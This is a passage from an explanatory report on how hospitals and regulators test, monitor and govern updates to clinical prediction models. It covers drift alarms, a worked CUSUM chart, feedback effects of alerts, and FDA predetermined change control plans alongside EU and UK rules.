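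More images helped, but no number up to 27 performed significantly better than the unchanged model. The largest improvement, judged against the hospital's measurements, was 1.4 mm, with a confidence interval from a 0.5 mm loss to a 3.3 mm gain. With 18 test patients, the study could reliably detect only improvements of about 3 mm or more, so it does not rule out a small benefit.

Whether a correction appeared to help also depended on which reference it was tested against. Adding a constant to every measurement cut the disagreement with a sonographer's measurements of the same images from 8.1 to 3.5 mm. The same kind of correction increased the disagreement with the hospital's measurements from 15.7 to 17.4 mm.

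### Whether each hospital should run its own test

Developers have traditionally tried to show that a model generalises by testing it on data from a few other hospitals. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that such tests are weak evidence of how well the model will work at the next hospital, especially when its inputs reflect how staff deliver care. They would question how a readmission model could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They propose that every hospital test a model on its own past records before using it, then run it silently, and repeat the validation over time.

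Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond One-Time Validation*, turn this into a procedure for device makers. The procedure starts with one external validation, then adds a test and, where feasible, fine-tuning at each hospital. The hospital and maker repeat both on a schedule, after events such as a change in clinical procedures, or when monitoring detects a shift. The researchers, three of whom list a device company as their affiliation, acknowledge that the approach is practical only if hospitals can obtain outcome labels with reasonable effort, and that rare outcomes may provide too few labels. They also acknowledge that a hospital cannot fine-tune a device without the maker, though it can stop using one that performs poorly.

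Others object to giving up external validation. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, calls it "a primary safety requirement" in high-stakes settings, because a model tested at one hospital may have learned patterns specific to that hospital's scanners and record-keeping. *From bedside to bench* considers it essential for any tool that will be used outside the setting where it was developed, though it agrees with *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no tool is ever fully validated. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes a middle position, matching the test to the intended use. Local tests on later patients, followed by a silent phase, may be enough for one hospital's own model, while a model that will be used elsewhere needs tests across hospitals.

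The middle position fits the evidence on retraining best. A local test most directly shows whether an update suits the hospital's current patients, but it can miss forgetting that affects patients elsewhere. If a maker retrains the veterans' kidney injury model on Michigan's records and sends it to both health systems, a test in Michigan alone will show only the improvement. Youssef and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning a model on data from its silent phase. The model that goes live then differs from the one that ran silently, so it needs another test on patients who arrived later.

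Reporting guidelines help readers judge whether a developer did any of this. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prevention in Cardiac Surgery*, the current ones include:

- TRIPOD+AI, for studies that develop or validate a prediction model
- DECIDE-AI, for early clinical evaluation of decision-support systems
- SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, for the protocols and results of trials.

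A related tool, PROBAST+AI, helps readers assess a study's risk of bias. These documents set standards for describing and appraising research, but leave developers and hospitals to decide how much loss of performance to tolerate. Hellmeier and colleagues found that existing guidelines and frameworks covered only superficially how to keep a model accurate after its first deployment.

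## How can hospitals tell that a model in use has become unreliable?

A hospital can detect a broken data feed within minutes, but it can confirm that predictions have become less accurate only after it learns what happened to the patients. Monitoring therefore combines early signs of change with slower measurements of accuracy. Both can mislead, because a change in the inputs may be harmless and an apparent loss of accuracy may result from good treatment.

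### What a hospital can watch, and how soon

Software can check inputs as they arrive for values that are missing, late or impossible. Such values can cause sudden errors, which *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) calls "hard failures". For example, a single extreme laboratory result can lead to a confident but wrong prediction. Drift usually causes a "soft failure", a gradual decline in performance that may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring.

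To look for drift before outcomes arrive, a hospital can compare recent data with data from a reference period and raise an alarm when the statistical distance between them exceeds a preset limit. This works for the model's inputs and for its scores. Once outcomes arrive, the hospital can measure accuracy directly. Guan and colleagues' rule raises an alarm when:

recent accuracy < accuracy in validation − tolerated loss

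| What the hospital watches | Earliest useful result | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, late or impossible inputs | Minutes to hours | A broken data feed, new units or new codes |
| Spread of scores and number of alerts | Days | An unexplained change in predicted risk |
| Mix of patients and typical input values | Days to weeks | Patients or record-keeping that differ from the training data |
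| Calibration | After outcomes arrive, with dozens of events | Predicted risks that are too high or too low |
| AUROC | After outcomes arrive, with hundreds of events | Worse ranking of patients |

When an outcome takes a long time to observe, Feng and colleagues suggest also tracking an earlier one. For example, a hospital could check how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival to five days, and notice a problem weeks sooner. The earlier outcome doesn't have to be a perfect substitute, because a false alarm only leads to an investigation.

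An AUROC calculated from few events can vary widely by chance. With 25 events in a week, a model whose true AUROC is 0.85 could easily measure between 0.75 and 0.95. With 325 events in a quarter, the range narrows to about 0.82–0.88. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 model whose AUROC stayed near 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 between periods. Nobody could tell whether the 0.66 was due to drift or chance without knowing how many patients each period included.

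### A cumulative-sum chart, step by step

Hospital quality teams have long used control charts to separate ordinary variation from changes that need investigation. One common type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, adds up small discrepancies over time.

Suppose a group of hospitals uses a kidney injury model that predicts 25 injuries in a typical week. The actual number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5. The hospitals want to know if injuries rise to 30 a week while the model still predicts 25. Each week they calculate:

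new total = old total + observed injuries − predicted injuries − 2.5

In an invented example, a model predicts about 25 injuries a week, and the true rate rises to 30 in week 4. To detect such a rise, hospital staff keep a running total. Each week they add the number of observed injuries, then subtract the predicted number and a further 2.5, which is half the rise they want to detect. If the total is negative, they reset it to 0. The total tends to fall while the model is well calibrated and grows by about 2.5 a week once injuries reach 30. Staff investigate when it passes 20.

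| Week | Predicted | Observed | Added to total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 23 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 29 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 25 | 26 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | 31 | +3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 28 | +0.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 25 | 34 | +6.5 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 25 | 30 | +2.5 | 13.0 |
| 8 | 25 | 27 | −0.5 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 25 | 33 | +5.5 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 25 | 32 | +4.5 | 22.5 (alarm) |

No single week's count looks alarming. A Shewhart chart, which judges each week separately, would usually raise an alarm only above 40 injuries, which is three standard deviations over the prediction. It detects a single disastrous week well but would take about 44 weeks on average to detect this smaller, lasting rise.

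A higher alarm limit gives the hospitals fewer false alarms but delays detection. The averages below are calculated as if weekly counts were normally distributed. With real counts of uncommon events, false alarms would be somewhat more frequent than these averages indicate.

| Alarm limit | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 months | 4 weeks |
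| 15 | 2.3 years | 6 weeks |
| 20 | 6.5 years | 8 weeks |
| 25 | 18 years | 10 weeks |

A limit of 10, which may seem reasonable for one model, would give a hospital with 50 such charts more than one false alarm a week. Staff would probably start to ignore the alarms. A limit of 20 would give the hospital one about every seven weeks. Waiting for outcomes adds to the delay. If the model predicted death within 90 days, an eight-week delay would become about 21 weeks.

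Feng and colleagues simulated a model that forecasts blood pressure 15 minutes ahead, so its outcomes are known sooner than for most hospital models. They changed the relation between the inputs and later blood pressure at the 30th patient, and the chart raised an alarm at the 35th.

An alarm doesn't show its cause, which could be a change in patients' risks or in the mix of patients. Feng and colleagues describe methods that distinguish the two by refitting the model to data from each possible date of change onward and testing whether the refitted version differs from the original. A difference suggests that the risks have changed, and the hospital can then decide whether to recalibrate, revise or retrain the model.

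### Drift alarms at seven Toronto hospitals

*Strategies to prevent AI model data shifts in hospitals*, from Healthcare in Europe, describes a York University study, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, of a system that warns when patients are at risk of dying in hospital. The researchers built the system and evaluated it on 143,049 patient encounters at seven large hospitals in the Toronto area. They monitored it by comparing the training data with data from later use, which they could do without knowing patients' outcomes.

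*Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports significant shifts in patients' demographics, hospital type, where patients were admitted from and important laboratory tests. A check of which shifts made predictions worse identified those involving hospital type, where patients were admitted from, patients' ages, changes in laboratory assays and the COVID-19 period.

Moving a model trained at community hospitals to academic hospitals was harmful, but moving one in the opposite direction was not. The two sets of records differ by the same amount in either direction, so an alarm based only on that difference would have sounded for both moves and been a false alarm for the second.

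The researchers also used drift alarms to decide when to continue training the model on newer data. These updates helped prevent harm from the pandemic's changes and improved performance over time. Models adapted to one type of hospital did better than a model trained on all the hospitals, which fits earlier evidence that adding distant records can make a training set worse. Healthcare in Europe gives no figures for these gains and doesn't report whether the updated models remained accurate for patients like those treated before the pandemic.

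### When inputs change but predictions stay accurate

With enough patients, a statistical test will detect differences too small to matter. If the average age of 20,000 patients rises from 64 to 64.5, the change is statistically significant but will barely affect most predictions. Testing many inputs also produces false alarms. ESTOP-AKI, the Chicago kidney injury model, has 59 inputs, so testing each at the usual 5% level would give about three per check even if nothing had changed.

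In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025), an informatics specialist who tests whether predictions drift reports that "they always do". Some of that drift follows the day of the week or the season. A hospital can reduce the alarms this drift sets off by comparing each result with the result expected for that time of year, and by paying most attention to the inputs that affect predictions most.

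A new treatment can lower patients' risk without changing their recorded inputs, so a model's predictions can become inaccurate while its inputs stay stable. Missing this failure is more dangerous than raising a false alarm when inputs change but predictions are still accurate. To detect it, a hospital has to keep collecting patients' outcomes and comparing them with the predictions.

### When treatment makes a good model look wrong

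Recorded outcomes can also make a model look less accurate than it is, because staff who respond to its alerts may prevent the events it predicted. Suppose 40 patients would develop dangerously low blood pressure without treatment, and a model flags 100 patients, including 30 of those 40. If staff respond to the alerts and prevent half of the 30 cases, the records will show 15 cases among flagged patients and 10 among the rest.

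| Measure | Without treatment | After staff act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the records | 40 | 25 |
| Precision | 30% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 60% |

The model is as good as before, but it would appear to have failed on every measure in the table. Feng and colleagues point out that the more effective a model is, the faster it will seem to deteriorate. Retraining in response would create the feedback problem described earlier. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which monitoring that accounted for this feedback avoided harmful retraining decisions.

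Hospitals can check the model's calibration separately for patients who scored below the alert threshold. If the model is still well calibrated for them and events have fallen only among flagged patients, the alerts may be preventing events. But a new treatment for high-risk patients would produce the same pattern. A holdout set would give clearer evidence, but it requires withholding the score for some patients.

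### Losses that an overall chart hides

A chart that covers all patients is slow to reveal harm to a small group. Suppose that after retraining, the kidney injury model predicts one injury a week among patients who resemble the earlier cohort, when two occur, but remains accurate for everyone else. Over 13 weeks, the hospitals would record 338 injuries where the model predicted 325, a difference well within the chance variation of about ±35. In the affected group, they would record 26 where the model predicted 13, a gap that would arise by chance about once in 1,000 quarters.

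Separate charts for every possible patient group would bring back false alarms, so a hospital could track only a few. The best candidates are groups for which the model lost accuracy in testing and groups with too few patients in the test to rule out a loss.

Reports from staff can catch some of what charts miss, but only if someone connects the reports. An informatics specialist in Owens and colleagues' study said that several nurses might each see a tool fail for one patient of a kind they rarely treat and dismiss it as a one-off. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes a partial solution at Duke Health in North Carolina. Staff who report a safety event can flag that it may involve AI, and a clinical reviewer then examines the event with the people responsible for the model.

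Pooling results across hospitals would also provide more events. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that automatically collects outcome data on certain AI tools, and Joyce and colleagues report that the registry can identify trends faster than a single hospital could. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* uses a computer simulation to test whether a shared service for radiology is feasible.

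### Monitoring thousands of personal models

False alarms and scarce data are both bigger problems when models are fine-tuned to individual patients. If a device maker had 10,000 personal glucose models, each with a monitoring chart that gave a false alarm once every 6.5 years on average, it would get about 30 false alarms a week. Each chart would also have too little data to detect rare failures.

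Pooling results across patients helps detect problems that affect many personal models at once. The maker can track the share of patients for whom the personal model predicts better than the population model, and break this down by sensor batch, software version and time since fine-tuning. If a faulty batch of sensors makes forecasts slightly worse for 500 people, the problem may show up in the pooled results long before it is visible in any one person's chart.

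Some failures affect only one patient, for example after a change of medication. For these, the device needs a rule for returning to the population model. It could run both models in the background and calculate each day:

new total = old total + personal model's error − population model's error

As before, a negative total resets to 0. If the personal model's average error is usually 3 mg/dL lower than the population model's, the total will stay near 0. If it becomes 4 mg/dL higher after the patient changes insulin, the total will reach 20 in five days, and the device could then switch to the population model. These numbers are illustrative, and a maker would have to test any limit on past data.

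The rule depends on frequent labels, and a patient who has a seizure only every few months would provide too few for the comparison. A maker might instead let that patient's personal model expire unless new labelled data show that it still works. The comparison should also use the version of the population model that the patient would receive, because a retrained version may no longer suit someone from the earlier cohort.

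### What hospitals do now

Most American hospitals that use predictive models report some monitoring. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey in which 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models after launch, and 58% did so for all or most. Another 18% didn't know whether they had. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives 58.1% as the share that monitored any models, but this appears to be the share that monitored all or most of them.

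The survey had a response rate of 51% and did not measure how good the monitoring was. Owens and colleagues' interviews with 21 experts suggest that much monitoring is basic. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic centre recalled that about five years earlier they had monitored nothing, and that they then started with a yearly check. Another informatics specialist described looking at a tool's performance "at some time point down the road" and comparing it with the published results. Neither method would reliably catch a sudden failure. One computer scientist had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense.

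The interviewees were a small, selected group, but other evidence supports their accounts. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* searched for studies up to February 2026 and included only 18, few of which monitored a model in live use. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two deployments in Britain's National Health Service and found that monitoring plans and rules for stopping were among the less complete items at launch.

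Hospitals can also monitor models in more detail. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a Mayo Clinic team that has released 17 algorithms into radiology practice since 2019. The team tracks how often staff use the tools, whether images reach the right algorithm, technical failures and user feedback. It has responded to problems by changing the routing rules or replacing a model. Tracking accuracy alone would miss some of these faults, because an algorithm that never receives an image makes no prediction to check.

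*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, none of which reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing a system after launch. This finding doesn't support Yesil's conclusion that human oversight vanishes once software goes live, because a study may not mention oversight that a hospital had in place. Yesil also doesn't name the review, so readers can't check which deployments it covered or how it defined oversight.

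### Who pays, and who can switch a model off

Monitoring takes continuing resources, mainly staff time. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* cites UW Health in Wisconsin, which uses dashboards and weekly reviews. It warns that treating this work as general IT overhead can hide whether staff have time for it without neglecting other services. Several of Owens and colleagues' interviewees doubted that IT departments could take on the work, and one suggested a new, well-paid role for maintaining models.

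Hospitals and vendors have no settled way to divide the costs of monitoring. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewees generally wanted to share responsibility, and one objected to letting vendors "mark their own homework". Two thought vendors should compensate hospitals for the information that monitoring provides, for example with a discount or paid research time. Feng and colleagues also see a conflict of interest when vendors monitor their own models, but note that a hospital working alone cannot learn from other hospitals' data. They expect hospitals and vendors to share the work, with hospitals making local adjustments and vendors larger updates.

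Hospitals also have incentives not to check whether a model has become unreliable. Owens and colleagues argue that an institution may avoid liability for harms it never knew about, and that it gains a competitive advantage by adopting new tools quickly.

Who has the authority to switch off a model is also often unclear. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 74% of hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, most often a special committee (66%) or department leaders (60%). Involving several groups can add expertise, but someone may need to decide what to do about a failing alert before a committee can meet. One person interviewed by Owens and colleagues proposed copying American hospital laboratories, where a single director is responsible for testing and oversight.

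Joyce and colleagues recommend that, before launch, the hospital set safety thresholds, plan how to pause or disable the tool, and name the person accountable for the final decision. They also recommend that the hospital reassign that responsibility when the person leaves, and that a separate team, with different members if possible, oversee the team that runs the model. Their plan also covers how staff will work without the tool, since clinicians who rely on an alert may otherwise miss patients when it stops.

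## What do regulators require when a medical model changes?

Regulators traditionally assess a medical device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely the same. A maker that later changes the device in a way that could affect patients generally has to apply again. This is awkward for a model that needs retraining every year, so American law now lets a maker use a predetermined change control plan to seek permission for a set of changes in advance. Whether the plan protects earlier patients depends mostly on the tests the maker writes into it.

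### When a change needs a new application

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most carry moderate risk and reached the market through 510(k) clearance, for which the FDA must find a device substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

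The maker of a cleared device needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change in intended use. For smaller changes, the maker only has to keep a record. The rule for approved devices is stricter and generally covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

The FDA first proposed change control plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The maker can release a change without a new application if the change follows an authorised plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025, which keeps these parts.

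The guidance is not binding, so a maker can propose a different approach that satisfies the law. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker has to follow it. According to the 2024 text, departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could respond with a seizure or an injunction.

### What a plan contains

The first part lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of patient or accepting the same signal from another brand of sensor. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device and whether people or software will install the changes. The FDA will consider plans for models that update automatically, and suggests that makers limit how much these updates can change the model.

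The second part, the modification protocol, covers four subjects:

- how the maker will collect data and keep test records away from the developers
- which parts of the model it will retrain, and what will trigger retraining
- how it will test the result, including the statistical methods and the criteria for passing
- how it will install the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards.

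In the third part, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how the tests address them. The maker also has to consider the combined effects of the changes. For example, retraining a model while adding a laboratory result as an input could push patients without that result down the list, as in the emergency department study described earlier.

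### One kidney injury update, step by step

Suppose a company sells a kidney injury alert for adults in hospital, and its authorised plan allows yearly retraining with the same inputs. The plan resembles one of the FDA's examples, a monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable. An update must significantly reduce false alarms, and its sensitivity can be at most 3 percentage points below the original model's.

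The company retrains the model and tests both versions. The table uses the invented results from the earlier section on testing, where each set of patients includes 1,000 kidney injuries. The false alarm rate is the share of patients without a kidney injury who trigger an alert.

| Test patients | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, updated | Change in points (95% interval) | False alarm rate, original | False alarm rate, updated |
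|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later cohort | 78% | 82% | +4.0 (+1.9 to +6.1) | 26% | 23% |
| Earlier cohort | 80% | 75% | −5.0 (−6.8 to −3.2) | 21% | 18% |
| Both combined | 79% | 78.5% | −0.5 (−1.9 to +0.9) | 23% | 20% |

The update passes if the plan calls for a test on the later cohort or on the two cohorts combined. It fails only if the plan requires a separate result for the earlier cohort, where even the most favourable end of the interval is a loss of more than 3 points.

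If an update fails its test, the FDA expects the company to record the result and keep the update off the market. The company can repeat the test if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. If the update passes, the company can release it without waiting for the FDA. The company documents the change, revises the device's labelling and tells users how performance has changed.

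The plan would not cover other changes to the same model. The table applies the FDA's examples for other devices to the kidney injury alert.

| Change | New application? | Similar FDA example |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining as planned, with all criteria met | No | A patient monitor with fewer false alarms |
| Retraining on labels from a new definition of kidney injury | Probably | Ventilator software tested against a different reference standard from the one in its plan |
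| Warning of injury further in advance than before | Probably | A monitor that begins to predict instability instead of detecting it |
| Use in children, when the FDA authorised the alert for adults | Yes | An imaging system extended to a new patient population |

The second row could soon matter because the draft KDIGO guideline would add biomarkers to the definition of kidney injury. A company that expects to adopt the new definition could try to include it in the plan from the start.

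### Whether the FDA requires tests on earlier patients

The 2024 guidance recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the latest modified version. This offers some protection against small losses that add up over several updates. But the guidance does not expressly call for testing each update on earlier patients, which is different from comparing it with an earlier model.

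The FDA recommends that test data represent the patients the device is for, including differences in age, sex, race and severity of disease. If patients like those in the earlier cohort still use the device, the test data should therefore include some of them. The FDA also suggests that makers identify high-risk subgroups to test, plan how they will notice a decline in performance in a subgroup after release, and consider when to restore an earlier version.

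However, including them may not be enough, as the combined result in the table above shows. The guidance also has makers explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that results reflect current patients and care. Replacing old records makes sense when they reflect outdated treatment, but a maker that replaces the whole test set can no longer measure forgetting.

### Changes for one hospital or one patient

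A plan can allow different versions of a device in different places. The FDA distinguishes global changes, which apply to every device, from local ones, which depend on the characteristics of a hospital or an individual patient. The maker should explain which conditions justify a local change and reflect site-specific versions in the labelling.

In the FDA's ventilator example, a maker retrains its software for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the hospitals where it applies. A company with a kidney injury model could similarly install the update only at hospitals whose patients resemble the later cohort, but it would need to have described this in the plan.

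Per-patient fine-tuning could also qualify as a local change, but none of the guidance's six worked examples involves a model fitted to one person. A maker of glucose forecasts could hardly submit separate results for 10,000 personal models, so it would more plausibly ask the FDA to authorise the fine-tuning procedure, with a minimum amount of personal data, limits on how far the model can change and a rule for returning to the population model. The FDA encourages makers to discuss unusual proposals before they apply.

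### Software that falls outside device review

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a device. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for hospital administration, general wellness, patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. It also excludes some software that supports clinical decisions, if the software meets several criteria. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

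These exclusions apply whether a hospital or a company wrote the software. A hospital's forecast of how many beds it will need is probably administrative. A kidney injury alert is harder to classify, because doctors may be able to check the reasoning behind a short list of risk factors but not behind a model with 160 decision trees. Retraining an excluded tool requires no FDA application or change control plan, so the hospital decides whether to test it on earlier patients.

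Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports in *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* that he argues these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices. Three experts whom RAPS interviewed supported the idea.

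### The FDA's contract with ECRI

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI will set up an advisory group of American hospitals that will supply 12 months of data. A Taiwanese news report that draws on the American trade press, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款* (康, 2026), adds that ECRI will test selected devices in its laboratory and build a public website with performance dashboards. The report also says that the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices.

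The project will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so its results will take time (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*). Meanwhile, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, has urged hospitals that buy AI devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline (Health Data Management, 2026, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*).

Detecting a harmful update from the pooled data would require records of which model version made each prediction and separate results for each patient group.

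### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, independent organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices. A maker must tell its notified body if it plans substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices. For the highest-risk devices, it also needs approval for changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use.

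The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for AI in devices that need a notified body. A maker needs a new assessment under the Act after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the maker did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If a model continues to learn in use, changes that the maker specified in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This exception is somewhat like an American change control plan, but the maker must still comply with the Medical Device Regulation.

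The original AI Act applied these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 August 2028 at the latest. The consolidated text of the Act gives the date now in force.

In 2023, the United Kingdom's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing principles for change control plans. Under these principles, plans should be limited in scope and supported by evidence. Since June 2025, makers that sell devices in Great Britain have had stronger legal duties to monitor them in use.

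In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) writes that the UK, the EU and the US moved more of their oversight of medical AI from initial approval to real-world use during 2026. Harvey expects conditional authorisation and monitoring duties to benefit patients only if regulators enforce the monitoring and someone pays for it.

Regulators may also adopt similar rules for change control plans. On 6 August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (IMDRF, 2026). It offers principles for regulators that want to write their own rules and lists what a maker's plan should include, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Each regulator still has to decide whether to adopt the principles.

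### How many devices have plans, and what the public can see

Only a small share of devices appear to have a plan. Medtech Insight's *International Regulators Issue Final Cybersecurity Guidance* reports around 107 FDA-authorised devices with one. If all of them use AI, that is about 7% of the 1,450 AI devices authorised by June 2026. The figure of 107 is undated, so the current share could be higher.

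No published study appears to have measured how often makers release test results after an update. The FDA recommends that labelling summarise a device's current performance and the data behind each change, and that public documents describe the planned tests. But the maker keeps the detailed results in its own records. If it later applies for another change, it should give the FDA a summary of the updates it has made, and the FDA does not intend to review again whether those updates were adequate. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to tell whether an update made predictions worse for a particular group.

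TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) describes a study that found only three of more than 1,300 devices had been evaluated for patient outcomes. Most devices therefore have little direct evidence of benefit to compare an update with.

### Flexible updating or stricter review

The main argument for flexibility is that an outdated model can also harm patients. If a model has begun to miss kidney injuries, patients remain at risk while the maker waits for permission to replace it. A plan lets the maker release a correction as soon as it passes the agreed tests, and easier updates may encourage makers to look for problems.

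The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that rules for generative AI devices could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment if they are too loose or too strict.

Plans help less when a change is unexpected. After the Boston hospital switched diagnosis codes, its sepsis model needed new inputs. A maker could have added them under a plan only if it had anticipated the switch, which was possible in that case but would not be for a new disease.

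The first argument for stricter review is that the maker has a conflict of interest. When the maker writes the plan, it chooses the test patients and how much loss of performance to tolerate, and it later runs the tests and judges the results. The FDA reviews the plan beforehand, but it cannot know at that point which patients a future version will work poorly for. In the simulations described earlier, Feng and colleagues also found that a series of individually acceptable updates can steadily reduce accuracy when the approval rule is weak.

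Some critics think the FDA needs new powers to deal with this, while others consider its existing powers sufficient. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in 2024 that the FDA identify the legal changes it needs to oversee AI devices. Congress has since required the FDA to assess whether it has enough authority to monitor the devices' performance after release.

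The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use has been in draft since January 2025. Finalising it is a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

People also disagree about who should be held responsible when a device fails. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold makers responsible for generative AI devices, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument partly applies to retrained prediction models too, because a hospital usually cannot inspect a vendor's training data. But the maker needs the hospital's data on patient outcomes to evaluate an update there.

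A plan could address much of the stricter side's concern without sending every update back to the FDA. It could name the groups to protect, including patients who resemble the earlier cohort, limit how much performance the model may lose in each group, and commit the maker to publishing the results. This would make updates slower and more expensive, and many groups will never have enough events for a conclusive test.
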